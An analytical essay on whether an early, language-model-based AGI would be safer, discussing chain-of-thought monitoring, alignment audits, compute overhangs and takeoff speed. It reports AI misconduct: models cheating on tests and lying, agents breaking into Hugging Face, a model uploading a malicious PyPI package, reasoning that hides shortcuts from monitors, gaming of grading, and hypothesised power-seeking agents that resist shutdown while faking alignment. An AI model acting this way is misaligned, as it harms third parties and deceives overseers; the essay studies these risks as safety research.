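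Developers could also agree in advance on when to stop improving their models and let alignment research catch up. They would need a measurement everyone trusts and a rule that applies before the danger is obvious, and both are easier to settle before the last few months of a race. Anthropic already has thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, nearly four months later. If developers took as long to notice that they had reached an agreed stopping point, most of a six-month period for automated research would be over.

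## Whether AGI built from language models would be safer

The date AGI arrives affects what kind of system people will have to align, as well as how much safety research gets done first. Today's leading systems are language models. Developers train a network to predict a vast amount of human text, then refine it by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers and actions that score well. If AGI arrives in 2028, it will probably be a language model too, because two years leaves little time to invent another method and scale it up. By 2045, another kind of system may have replaced language models.

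Forethought considers this the most convincing reason to think an AI takeover less likely on a short timeline, although it still expects the risk to be lower overall on a long one. The argument needs an early AGI to be more likely than a late one to be a language model, and it needs language models to be safer than whatever might replace them. If nothing else changes with the date, the effect on a risk estimate is the product of two gaps:

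late risk − early risk = [P(language model, if early) − P(language model, if late)] × [risk from another design − risk from a language model]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early AGI has a 90% chance of being a language model and a late one 50%, and that the risk of catastrophe is 20% from a language model and 40% from anything else. The risk is then 22% for an early arrival and 30% for a late one. This 8-point difference is the 40-point gap in the chance of a language model multiplied by the 20-point gap in risk. On McAleese's straight line, arriving ten years sooner raises the risk by about ten points because less alignment research gets done, so the 8 points would cancel most of that increase. If either gap were half as large, the difference would be only 4 points.

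### What models learn from text

In 2023 Jan Leike was co-leading a new OpenAI team that aimed to work out within four years how to align superintelligence. He told 80,000 Hours that recent developments had made him more hopeful. A few years earlier, he said, AGI had seemed likely to come from agents trained by reinforcement learning in something like Universe, a collection of games and other software environments. Those agents might have become very good at winning games without understanding language, morality or what people care about. Forethought similarly contrasts language models with an AI trained from scratch to win at StarCraft, a strategy video game.

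The developers of a game-playing agent would have to convey everything they wanted through rewards. A language model is trained on millions of descriptions of promises, cruelty and consent before anyone trains it to pursue a goal. Further training has to pick out a behavior the model can already describe, which should be much easier than teaching it from nothing. Leike said that fairly little data was enough for this. In OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which trained language models on human preferences, people preferred a small model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was about a hundred times larger.

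A model could understand human values without acting on them, so the argument also depends on training on text not producing dangerous goals. The evidence on this so far is encouraging. In early 2024 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that scaling up this training would by itself cause catastrophic misalignment at 5 to 10%. Hubinger (2025), *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, lowered the estimate to 1 to 5%. He had expected training on prediction alone to produce a predictor with no goals about the world, and that has held up as models have grown much larger.

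Training on text may also affect safety more than researchers assumed. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* describes an experiment in which most of the Gemini models' safety-relevant properties seemed to come from the initial training on text combined with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning seemed to contribute less, which surprised the team. The researchers warn that this may not hold for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini.

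### Reasoning in words

Language models solve hard problems largely by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. People or other AI systems can read those steps for signs that the model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and elsewhere, calls this a unique opportunity for safety but warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed.

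The standard network design requires a language model to write out its reasoning when a task is difficult. Nobody chose that design for safety, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak 2025) says "we got lucky". Models also struggle to keep information out of the text, even when told to. An AI that reasoned entirely in internal numbers would leave no written record of its reasoning.

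Redwood Research has proposed measuring this difference by, roughly, the longest sequence of reasoning steps a system could carry out without putting any of them into natural language. Anyone who knows the design and the training plan can determine this before training starts. The measure clearly separates today's kind of model, even scaled up heavily, from the designs that worry Redwood most. It is only a proxy for whether people can follow the reasoning, since later training can make the text more or less informative. Still, it makes this part of the safety claim easier to check than a claim about whether a model has absorbed good values.

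Developers have tried to protect this advantage. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explains that the company tries to reward its models for results without judging the reasoning that led to them. A model trained this way has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention in its reasoning. Pachocki says OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first such model from users mainly to avoid later pressure to make that reasoning presentable.

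### Research that already fits

Much current alignment research is about language models, so more of it will be useful if AGI is one. One example is automated auditing, which Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, calls the best measure of alignment so far, though a very imperfect one. An AI auditor puts the model in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it can prevent only by harming people, and tries to get it to misbehave. A separate model then grades the model's response. Leike, who works at Anthropic, reports that when an audit exposes a fault, quite simple additions to the training data often fix it.

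This method relies on a model that understands a situation described in words and acts on it in ways people can follow. Researchers would have to rebuild much of it for a system that learned and reasoned differently. Ord's worry that early researchers will work on the wrong problem therefore applies much less to an AGI that arrives soon.

For the same reason, a long wait would help less. If a new design replaces language models in 2040, some of the earlier alignment research will no longer apply, so a forecaster shouldn't count all of the years before then as preparation. Work on institutions, computer security and the general problem of supervising a smarter system would remain more useful.

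### A brain-like successor

In 2025 Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, gave a detailed and alarming account of what might replace language models. He thinks the human cortex is more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts out random, and that this algorithm largely explains human intelligence. He argues that it can't be very complicated, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in a rather small genome, and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, science, computers and rockets.

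Byrnes expects researchers will eventually find a comparable algorithm. An AI that used it could learn a new job as a person does, by reading about it and practising, so nobody would have to collect data or build a training environment for that job. A fast AI might do the equivalent of months or years of human study in one day and end up knowing more about a subject than any expert.

He thinks language models, by contrast, get nearly all their power from imitating human text. On his account this made them capable quickly, but limits them to roughly what people already know, and he doesn't expect them to become AGI. The brain-like design would be more dangerous in several ways:

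- It might need only about as much computing power as one consumer gaming chip, both to train and to run.
- A small group that few people were watching could discover it.
- It could go from unimpressive to superhuman with little warning.
- Its motives would come from a reward signal that its builders wrote, without the human-like habits that language models pick up by imitation.

Byrnes acknowledges that most alignment researchers now find this picture extremely unlikely or think events have already refuted it. People who replied to him raised several objections.

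Some doubted that the brain works so differently from a language model. The cortex and a language model may both build a predictive model of the world, in which case AGI could be a language model with some extra parts. One commenter noted that several rival network designs perform about as well as the standard one but not much better, which suggests that scale matters more than a better algorithm. Someone replied that all these designs might share the limits of one general approach.

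Others doubted that the change would be sudden. Byrnes concedes that technologies with enormous potential for profit rarely appear all at once, though he can point to a few simple ideas that came surprisingly late, such as wheels on suitcases. But an incomplete version of the brain-like algorithm would probably come before the complete one. If that version was useful, alone or combined with a language model, large developers would notice and invest in it, and the change would be more gradual and more public than Byrnes fears.

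The claim that language models can't go beyond existing human knowledge has held up worst. A commenter asked why reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers couldn't teach models things that no person knew. By September 2026 Pachocki was describing reasoning models as starting to push the boundaries of science. That is hard to reconcile with such a limit, though it doesn't prove that language models can become AGI.

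It is also uncertain whether a brain-like AI would have bad motives. If it really worked like a brain, its builders might be able to make it kind by copying whatever makes some people kind. One commenter thought creating many brilliant and unusually kind artificial minds sounded like a decent plan. But the builders would have to know which features of the brain produce kindness, and they might get the intelligence working before they found out.

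One critic argued that the success of language models is the only reason anyone has a very short timeline, so if they stall, nobody has much reason to expect a better design within five or ten years. Another commenter answered that experiments using as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime have only recently become affordable. That amount, very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 in 2030. Even so, the estimated chance of AGI within a decade if progress stalled was only about 20%.

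Byrnes's view strongly supports the claim that language models are safer than the systems that will follow them, but he also denies that language models will become AGI. If he is right, an early AGI would be a brain-like system that arrived before people had prepared for it, which is worse than a late one. Anyone who uses his account of the danger to argue that an early AGI would be safer therefore has to explain why he is wrong about language models.

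Someone who is unsure about this can still learn from the date. Suppose they think there is a 75% chance that language models will become AGI. They give AGI a 75% chance of coming early if so, and only a 25% chance if it has to wait for another design. Then

P(language model, if early) = (0.75 × 0.75) / (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 90%

The same calculation for a late arrival gives 50%. These figures, also used in the opening example, differ because an early AGI would be evidence that Byrnes was wrong about language models.

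### How current models behave

By several measures, language models have become better behaved as they have become more capable. Leike was getting nervous in early 2025 because, among the first models to receive a lot of reinforcement learning, Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. Over the next six months or so, the trend reversed. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. Audits found OpenAI's GPT-5.2 about as well aligned as Opus 4.5.

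Some models can tell when they are being tested, which could make these results look better than they should. Leike's team examined the internals of Anthropic's models and concluded that this played a fairly small part in their results. He could not draw the same conclusion about other companies' models.

Later reports are consistent with this. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that several measures of alignment have improved, but not enough to keep up with the higher stakes of more capable models. Pachocki calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly better aligned" than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the safety researcher David Dalrymple also finds current models more aligned than he expected, but the low end of his range for existential risk from AI is still 5%.

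Leike, Hubinger and Pachocki all work for companies that sell these models, so they have some incentive to see progress. But Leike and Hubinger also stress that this progress proves little. Leike describes current alignment work as being "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Once a model's work is too advanced for people to judge, developers won't be able to find and fix faults in the same way. Any superintelligence would raise that problem, so language models are at most a better starting point for dealing with it.

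Pachocki's essay describes how one current approach to alignment training goes wrong. Developers reward the model during reinforcement learning for following a written set of principles. This works well in the average case but is brittle, because the model may not apply the principles in situations unlike those in training. Pachocki gives the example of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions that plainly violated the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

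The other approach relies more directly on human text. Developers add examples of good conduct, or steer the model toward the well-behaved characters in its training text. The weakness appears when they then train the model hard on very difficult goals. A model whose reasoning sounded decent at first can learn to distort it to justify whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki thinks recent security incidents involving another company's model were probably an example of this.

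Anthropic describes one incident that fits his account. Its Mythos 5 model went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic blames the model's tendency to disregard or misread such evidence and its willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. It considers this incident more serious than the cases in its earlier reports.

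Examples like these show that language models can be dangerous, but not that another design would be safer. A game-playing agent with the same abilities might have done worse, and it wouldn't have left investigators a written explanation. The failures matter to the comparison mainly because Pachocki traces some of them to the pressure of reinforcement learning, the part of training that language models share with game-playing agents.

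### The Gemini 4 Argon result

The clearest safety advantage of language models is that people can read their reasoning, but Pachocki reports that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on this because the text captures a shrinking share of what newer, more capable models do. He hopes researchers can reverse this trend, partly by training other systems to monitor a network's internal activity as well as its words, but he expects doubts about monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress.

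In October 2026, Google published results from a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts on tasks had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). By the end of the run, the model used 61% fewer words associated with taking shortcuts, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions had risen by 26%.

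The share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

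This was one small run, and no part of it went into a model that Google released. At the end of the run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) sensibly cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. It also reports that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, though in rare cases during training the model tried to game its grading.

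The result shows that a language model's reasoning is useful for safety only if developers train it carefully. A company could lose much of the benefit by mistake, or give it up to get a model that looked better behaved. So the risk from an early AGI depends partly on who builds it, and different developers' models already cheat at very different rates.

### More reinforcement learning

In 2023, Leike contrasted a system that learns about people first with one that learns to win first. Today's models learn about people and then learn to win, and the second stage has grown. In the 2023 debate over OpenAI's case for short timelines, one critic called the choice between language models and reinforcement-learning agents a false one because companies would build agents out of language models, as they have since done.

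Hubinger considers this later stage the main danger. In early 2024 he gave a 10 to 15% chance of catastrophe from what he calls misaligned personas. A model trained on human text can imitate many characters, and training that rewards results may favour one with bad motives. So far such characters have been easy to detect, partly because they resemble the villainous AIs of fiction and state their plans openly in their reasoning. A smarter model could instead imitate its best guess at a real misaligned superintelligence, which would be harder to detect.

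He gave a higher figure, 20 to 25%, for training on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods. A company might, for example, train an AI chief executive by rewarding it for profits over several years. Money, influence and protection from shutdown help with almost any such goal, so the training would favour a system that seeks them. The system would also have a reason to appear aligned, since developers who noticed its goals would try to change them. Enough of this training might replace the characters learned from text with a single agent that pursues its own long-term aims.

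In November 2025 Hubinger thought developers had hardly begun this kind of training but were clearly moving toward it. He pointed to Vending-Bench, which tests how well a model can run a business for long-term profit. A company could easily train models on something similar. In the incidents of 2026, models did harm to complete tasks they had been given, which is less extreme than pursuing secret goals for years.

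A more optimistic reply to Hubinger is that training agents on long tasks will make them more single-minded, but probably not enough to make them dangerous. On this view, language models start out so close to ordinary human decency, with so much room for error, that a moderate change won't undo it, and each generation can help developers align the next. Leike's account partly supports this view, because alignment improved during 2025 while companies were still increasing reinforcement learning. That rules out the simplest version of the worry, in which every increase makes models worse, but it doesn't show what would happen after much more training on months-long tasks that people can't easily check.

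For AGI to arrive soon, developers also need AI to master long tasks. An AI that can do nearly all cognitive work must be able to manage projects, run organisations and recover from its own mistakes, and training on such work is an obvious way to develop those abilities. The training that brings AGI early may therefore remove some of the safety advantage of an early arrival. In the opening example, a forecaster who thinks heavy reinforcement learning would raise a language model's risk from 20% to 30% should halve the benefit of an early arrival, from 8 percentage points to 4.

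### From language models to their successor

The design of AGI might also change before it has caused or prevented a catastrophe. There are already small signs of such a change. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, which makes the model more efficient but leaves part of its reasoning outside natural language. The network repeatedly passes its internal state through some of its layers before it produces the next piece of text.

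Astra's recurrent architecture is a smaller change than it first sounded. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* explains that Astra doesn't build up an unlimited hidden memory during a task, and that OpenAI has probably limited the number of repetitions so that Astra can't do much more hidden reasoning than earlier models. It still calls the technique a step toward a paradigm with more opaque reasoning. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that repeating layers doesn't in itself suppress written reasoning. A model may need fewer written steps, but making an ordinary model larger has the same effect.

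If Raschka is right, Astra is not a sharp break with earlier models, but reasoning could also gradually become less readable without any new design. The technique mostly saves money. Developers will have the same incentive to adopt other designs that reason less in words, and perhaps no single step will look like the end of the paradigm.

A larger change could come from models driving more of their own development. Pachocki expects this to happen over the next few years, and OpenAI is directing its research toward it. Fortune (2026) reports that by September 2026, the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI had reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding office hours for technical problems because agents handled much of that work. But people still set the research priorities and chose which ideas to pursue, and more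 than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Agents like these make it easier for people to test a lot of ideas, but they aren't inventing new paradigms. An AGI presumably could. A brain-like algorithm that human researchers would have found in 2045 might then appear in 2029, a few months after a language model became good enough to look for it. An early AGI of the safer kind would have led to a superintelligence of the more dangerous kind.

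Suppose half of all language-model AGIs would quickly be replaced by another design, whether they arrived early or late, and that the risk depends only on the final design. The chance that the final system is a language model falls from 90% to 45% for an early arrival and from 50% to 25% for a late one. The difference between the early and late chances therefore shrinks from 40 percentage points to 20, and the benefit of an early arrival falls from 8 points to 4. If heavier reinforcement learning also raised a language model's risk to 30%, the benefit would be only 2 points.

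This calculation probably understates the benefit, because the first AGI would influence what came after it. Like Carlsmith, Leike thinks people should aim first for an AI they can trust to do alignment research, not for an aligned superintelligence. A well-aligned language model might warn its developers against a dangerous design, or work out how to make it safe. Its help would matter less if competition pushed the developers to switch to the new design before it was safe.

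A later design would not necessarily be worse, since researchers with twenty years to choose might find one that is easier to understand and control. Some already think such designs exist but are impractical. However, if companies chose language models because they worked well, and the safety advantages were mostly luck, there is no particular reason to expect the next design to share them. Still, human writing is such a rich and cheap source of knowledge that a successor would probably learn from it too, and might keep some of those advantages.

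The reason AGI arrives late also matters. If it comes in 2045 because language models reached their limits, it will have some other design, and much of today's alignment research may not apply to it. If governments held language models back for two decades, the first AGI could still be a language model, and researchers would have spent those decades studying the right kind of system.

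## Unused computing power and the speed of takeoff

If researchers find a better design than language models, the number of chips already in data centres will partly determine how suddenly it replaces them. Developers could immediately scale up a design that needed a tenth of the world's chips, but they would have to wait for factories to make more if it needed ten times the world's supply. OpenAI's 2023 case for an early AGI assumed that the compute overhang, the spare computing power available to a new method, would be smaller if AGI came soon.

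### How an overhang builds up

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) defines an overhang as the extent to which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and nobody stopped them. An overhang builds up when something holds AI back, such as a missing idea or a legal limit on the size of training runs, while chips get cheaper and better each year and people buy more of them for existing uses. Once the obstacle is gone, developers can train a far larger system than any before, or run a huge number of copies, and AI makes several years' progress in months.

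Suppose the price of computing power halves every two years and researchers find the crucial method ten years late. The price will have halved five times by then, so the same training budget will buy 32 times as much computing power. Prices have recently fallen a little faster than that. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, the same budget would buy about 54 times as much after ten years.

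The number of chips is also growing. Juniewicz and You (2026) report in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49, the yearly growth factor for computing power per dollar, suggests that spending on these chips grew by roughly 68% a year, so higher spending added more computing power than better chips did. If AI seemed stuck for a decade, that spending would probably fall, and the stock of chips would grow much more slowly than now.

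A late AGI doesn't necessarily come with an overhang. Researchers might work steadily for ten years, use each year's chips as they arrive, and reach AGI using about as much computing power as anyone can assemble. If everyone instead stopped for ten years and then built AGI almost at once, it would arrive on the same date, but with ten years of hardware improvements still unused.

| Why AGI comes late | What happens to chips meanwhile | Spare computing power when AGI arrives |
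|---|---|---|
| AGI needs far more computing power than today's systems | Developers use new chips as they arrive | Little for a larger training run |
| A crucial idea is missing | People buy chips for weaker AI and other work | A lot, if the new method runs on those chips |
| Governments limit training runs and later lift the limit | Sales continue, probably more slowly | Some, depending on how much sales slowed |
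| War or regulation restricts chip-making | The stock grows slowly | Little |

### Two meanings of overhang

Soon after OpenAI published its argument, a reader objected that the argument had the overhang backwards. If AGI came very soon, companies would have spent far less on training than they could, and they could increase that spending greatly once they saw that a method worked. In this sense the overhang is the room left to increase spending on training, and it is probably larger on a short timeline.

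Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and it expects such trends to continue through 2030. If growth then stopped, an AGI that arrived at the end of 2028 would still have two years of growth ahead of it, a 25-fold increase, while one that arrived in 2035 would have none.

Developers couldn't get the full 25-fold increase at once, because a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. They could expand training faster by reassigning chips from other work. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* notes that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments, with the rest split between final training runs and serving users. If, hypothetically, a final training run used a tenth of a company's chips, the company could make the next run up to ten times larger without buying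 more chips.

The room for more spending is already shrinking. The cost of a leading training run rises about 3.5 times a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They can borrow, but probably not enough to keep up this pace for long. So in this first sense AGI would be safer if it came later, but most of the benefit would come within a few years, once spending levelled off.

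In the second sense, the overhang is the gap between the computing power developers use to build the first AGI and the amount an efficient version needs. The first AGI will probably be wasteful, and AI researchers may soon afterwards find a version that does the same work with much less computing power. If developers build AGI early, they have fewer chips to build it with, so this gap should be smaller. OpenAI's claim makes most sense on this reading.

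Even without a more efficient version, developers could make many copies, because training a model takes much more computing power than running it. Astral Codex Ten explains a calculation by the researcher Tom Davidson. Suppose a developer trains an AGI with 10³² operations over four months, or about 10⁷ seconds. It then uses a tenth of the same chips to run copies that each need 10¹⁶ operations a second:

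copies = 0.1 × (10³² / 10⁷) / 10¹⁶ = 10⁸

That makes 100 million copies. Davidson estimated that doubling the efficiency of AI software would take about 4 million researcher-years by then. If the copies could divide up the work, they would finish within about a month.

An AGI trained with less computing power would leave its developer fewer chips for running copies. One reader of AI Impacts pointed out that a model three times larger takes nine times as much computing power to train but only three times as much to run. By that rule, the number of copies grows with the square root of the training compute. If an early AGI needed only 10²⁸ operations to train, a ten-thousandth of Davidson's figure, the developer could run a hundredth as many copies, or one million.

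This is an advantage of an early date, but a million copies would still be fifty times the 20,000 human software researchers in Davidson's example. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. Those chips will belong to many companies, and an AGI might need more computing power than today's models. Even so, an AGI in 2028 is unlikely to be short of chips.

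### Building chips faster

In February 2024, a year after OpenAI published its argument, newspapers reported that Sam Altman was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. The journalist Garrison Lovely predicted that Altman wouldn't get the money but noted that even 1% of it would nearly double a year's spending on chip-making equipment. If an early AGI is safer because the world has few chips, building chips as fast as possible removes that advantage. Lovely later added that OpenAI had signed deals in 2025 for up to $1.5 trillion of computing power.

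*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites this as evidence that Altman's argument was only ever an excuse. It may have been, but that wouldn't make the argument wrong. The chips themselves are a stronger objection, because they change how much spare computing power an early AGI would find.

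One of Lovely's readers defended the chip plans because he thought an AGI would have fewer easy gains to seize in a world that had already advanced every technology, including chips. Steven Byrnes answered with two thought experiments. If all of the next century's technical and economic progress happened overnight, powerful AGI would exist tomorrow and takeoff would last a day. If instead everyone on Earth slept for twenty years and then resumed where they left off, AGI would come twenty years later and takeoff would be just as fast.

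So an earlier AGI doesn't always mean a slower takeoff than a later one. Byrnes argued that anyone who expects a slow takeoff must have some bottleneck in mind. Many people think the bottleneck is the limited number of chips, in which case they should especially not want more chips to be made. The reader conceded that he might have overstated his case.

Another reader, who said he worked on AI chips, thought the danger came from chips that pile up while nobody is working on AI. New AI chips go straight into data centres, where developers learn from each larger system before they build the next. Many of these chips also suit only the kind of network common today, so a very different design couldn't use them well.

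This argument has some merit, because few AI chips are now idle. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. But a company that built an AGI could switch chips from serving chatbot customers to running copies of the AGI. Even chips specialised for language models would work if the AGI were itself a language model, as an early one probably would be.

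Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, it grows nearly 120-fold in four years. When Altman made his argument, "soon" could have meant while chips were still scarce by today's standards, but it can no longer mean that.

The capacity to run AI agents is growing faster than raw computing power. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares that increase with a 2.6-fold rise in computing power. At that rate, inference capacity doubles about every five and a half months. This supports part of OpenAI's reasoning, since an AGI that arrived a year later could run many more copies of itself. But it also means that an advantage based on scarce chips disappears quickly, even if AGI still counts as early.

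### When a limit on training ends

People usually discuss overhangs in connection with a pause in AI development, but forecasters need to consider them too, because AGI might come late as a result of government limits on training runs. AI Impacts compares two simple models. In one, developers catch up as soon as the limit ends, and AI jumps to the level it would have reached without the limit. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a five-year pause delays everything by five years and leaves takeoff unchanged. AI Impacts thinks the actual outcome would fall somewhere between the two but doesn't know where.

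Full catch-up is unlikely, because developers learn from each training run. A run of 10²⁸ operations would probably go better for a team that had done one of 10²⁷ the year before. Better AI also brings in revenue, investors and talented staff, and helps with research, so a developer that had to stop would lose some of these benefits. Catch-up would also require the limit to end suddenly. If governments raised it a little each year, developers would have no backlog of unused computing power.

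One commenter calculated that a three-year pause would be followed by a training run about 32,000 times larger in effect. He assumed that hardware and training methods would each improve 64-fold and that the largest budgets would double every year, an eightfold increase over the pause. He got the hardware figure by comparing two gaming cards and assuming that three more generations would each bring the same fourfold gain.

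If hardware improved at the 49% a year that Epoch AI has measured, three years of progress would multiply available computing power by 3.3. With the commenter's eightfold growth in budgets, the increase would be about 26-fold. Better methods would add to this gain, but the size of their contribution is a guess because developers couldn't test their ideas at full scale during the pause.

The commenter was answering an essay that expected a pause to slow the chip industry as well. If AI companies couldn't train larger models, chip manufacturers would expect fewer orders, so they would probably invest less in research and build fewer factories. The commenter replied that people would go on buying chips to run existing models. He was probably right about a short pause, since demand for tokens now exceeds supply. During a ten-year pause, chip sales might depend much more on whether buyers still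 expected AI to improve.

The essay also argued that an overhang reduces the time safety researchers have only if AI uses it up in less time than takeoff would otherwise have taken. Suppose takeoff would last two years without a pause. If developers needed two years after a pause to build data centres and learn to train at the new scale, researchers would still have two years with nearly superhuman systems. They would lose most of that time only if developers used up the overhang in a few months.

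### Precedents in other technologies

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, searched for overhangs in the history of technology by going through several hundred graphs from a database of 135 technologies and a set of 21 case studies. He was looking for a case where something outside a technology stopped its progress while an important input kept improving, and the technology then caught up quickly.

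The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War redirected industry, and didn't properly resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get the engines until after 1958. Once someone put one in a car, the record rose very fast for two years, then stalled again without quite reaching the old trend.

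Heninger thinks overhangs are rare for reasons that would also apply to AI. Temporary bans tend to last, and when governments lift one, they often leave stricter rules behind. In the 1970s, scientists suspended experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then replaced the suspension with guidelines, parts of which remain. Investors and skilled people also leave a field that looks closed. He adds that campaigners for nuclear power expect lighter regulation to return construction costs to their 1960s level, perhaps a tenth of today's, but don't expect it to bring decades of missed progress at once.

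Readers suggested American aircraft carriers as a counterexample. Naval treaties restricted warships between the wars, and the United States then expanded its fleet from seven large carriers to more than thirty during the Second World War. A naval history writer objected that a war with Japan would have led to a huge building programme with or without the treaties. Heninger looked for data on the size of navies but decided they were too unreliable to settle the question.

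His search is reasonable evidence that technologies don't usually leap forward after a ban. This evidence is limited because few technologies have gone through a long, complete ban that ended suddenly. The search also leaves out the other main way an overhang could arise, where researchers lack an idea.

Heninger did find something like that in fibre-optic cables. Progress paused because the next generation needed three separate changes to work together, and once engineers had made all three, performance rose rapidly back to its earlier trend. He set the case aside because the pause came from the technology itself. But it may be the most relevant precedent he found for someone who expects AGI to come late because language models reach their limits.

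### Why an early AGI might mean a faster takeoff

MIRI replies to OpenAI that scarce chips wouldn't keep takeoff slow. Even an AI that needed much of the world's computing power might be clever enough to discover better algorithms and chip designs. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a scenario in which these advances soon lead to a thousand smarter-than-human AIs that think thousands of times faster than people. It also notes that if the computing power is needed for training, the chips become free to run copies as soon as training ends.

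To show the room for improvement, it compares a data centre, which uses as much electricity as a small city, with a person, who uses about as much as a large light bulb. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because one data centre runs many copies of a model at once. But even a thousandfold gain in efficiency would far exceed the 32-fold or 54-fold gain from ten years of cheaper chips. A fast takeoff might then be possible at either date.

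Some people go further and expect longer timelines to bring slower takeoffs. AI can speed up its own development in two ways. It can improve software, which runs on existing chips, so the next round of improvement can begin within weeks or months. It can also help produce more and better chips, but this takes years because people have to build factories and data centres. If better software is enough to reach AGI and go beyond it, AGI will probably come soon and takeoff will be fast. If software progress stalls without more chips, AGI will come later and takeoff will be limited by how quickly people can build those facilities.

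Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is equally likely that software alone can drive takeoff and that it can't. If it can, there is an 80% chance that AGI comes early and an 80% chance that takeoff is fast. If it can't, those chances are 30% and 20%. Then

P(software is enough, if early) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 73%

An early AGI therefore has a 64% chance of a fast takeoff, compared with 33% for a late AGI. The early date is evidence for a fast takeoff here, but doesn't cause it.

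Davidson's model shows what the two loops depend on. He assumed that training an AI able to do every job would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one able to do 20% of jobs, where effective compute counts better software as well as more hardware. His central estimate was that AI would go from being able to do 20% of jobs to all of them in about three years, then reach superintelligence within another year. Most of the late acceleration came from software. As Astral Codex Ten explains, the acceleration goes away if researchers can't divide up the work or have to keep waiting for slow steps such as making chips.

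Hardware would also contribute more to an early takeoff than to a late one, because spending on compute would still be growing rapidly. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would cover a 10,000-fold gap in 5.7 years, even if software didn't improve. If AGI came after spending had levelled off, and developers gained only the 49% a year from better chips, the same gap would take 23 years. Better software would shorten both periods.

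Some evidence suggests that the software loop has started. The best is METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, mostly thanks to AI. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, reports a similar surge. But that figure values the agents' work at the prices OpenAI charges customers, so it measures how much researchers use agents rather than how much the agents help.

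It is much less clear that software progress could continue without more chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that spending on computing power is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Both companies are therefore getting more chips and better agents at the same time, and Tadepalli attributes more than half of Anthropic's acceleration to causes other than AI. Nobody has yet observed how better agents affect the pace of progress when the supply of chips stays fixed.

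### Altman's change of mind

Altman now expects a faster takeoff than he did in 2023. He said so most clearly in a February 2026 interview at Express Adda, an event held by the *Indian Express* newspaper. Nearly 39 minutes into the recording, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*, he says it will be "a faster takeoff than I originally thought" and calls this stressful. A few minutes later he describes AGI as "pretty close" and superintelligence as "not that far off". The reason he gives is that OpenAI's internal models are already speeding up its research.

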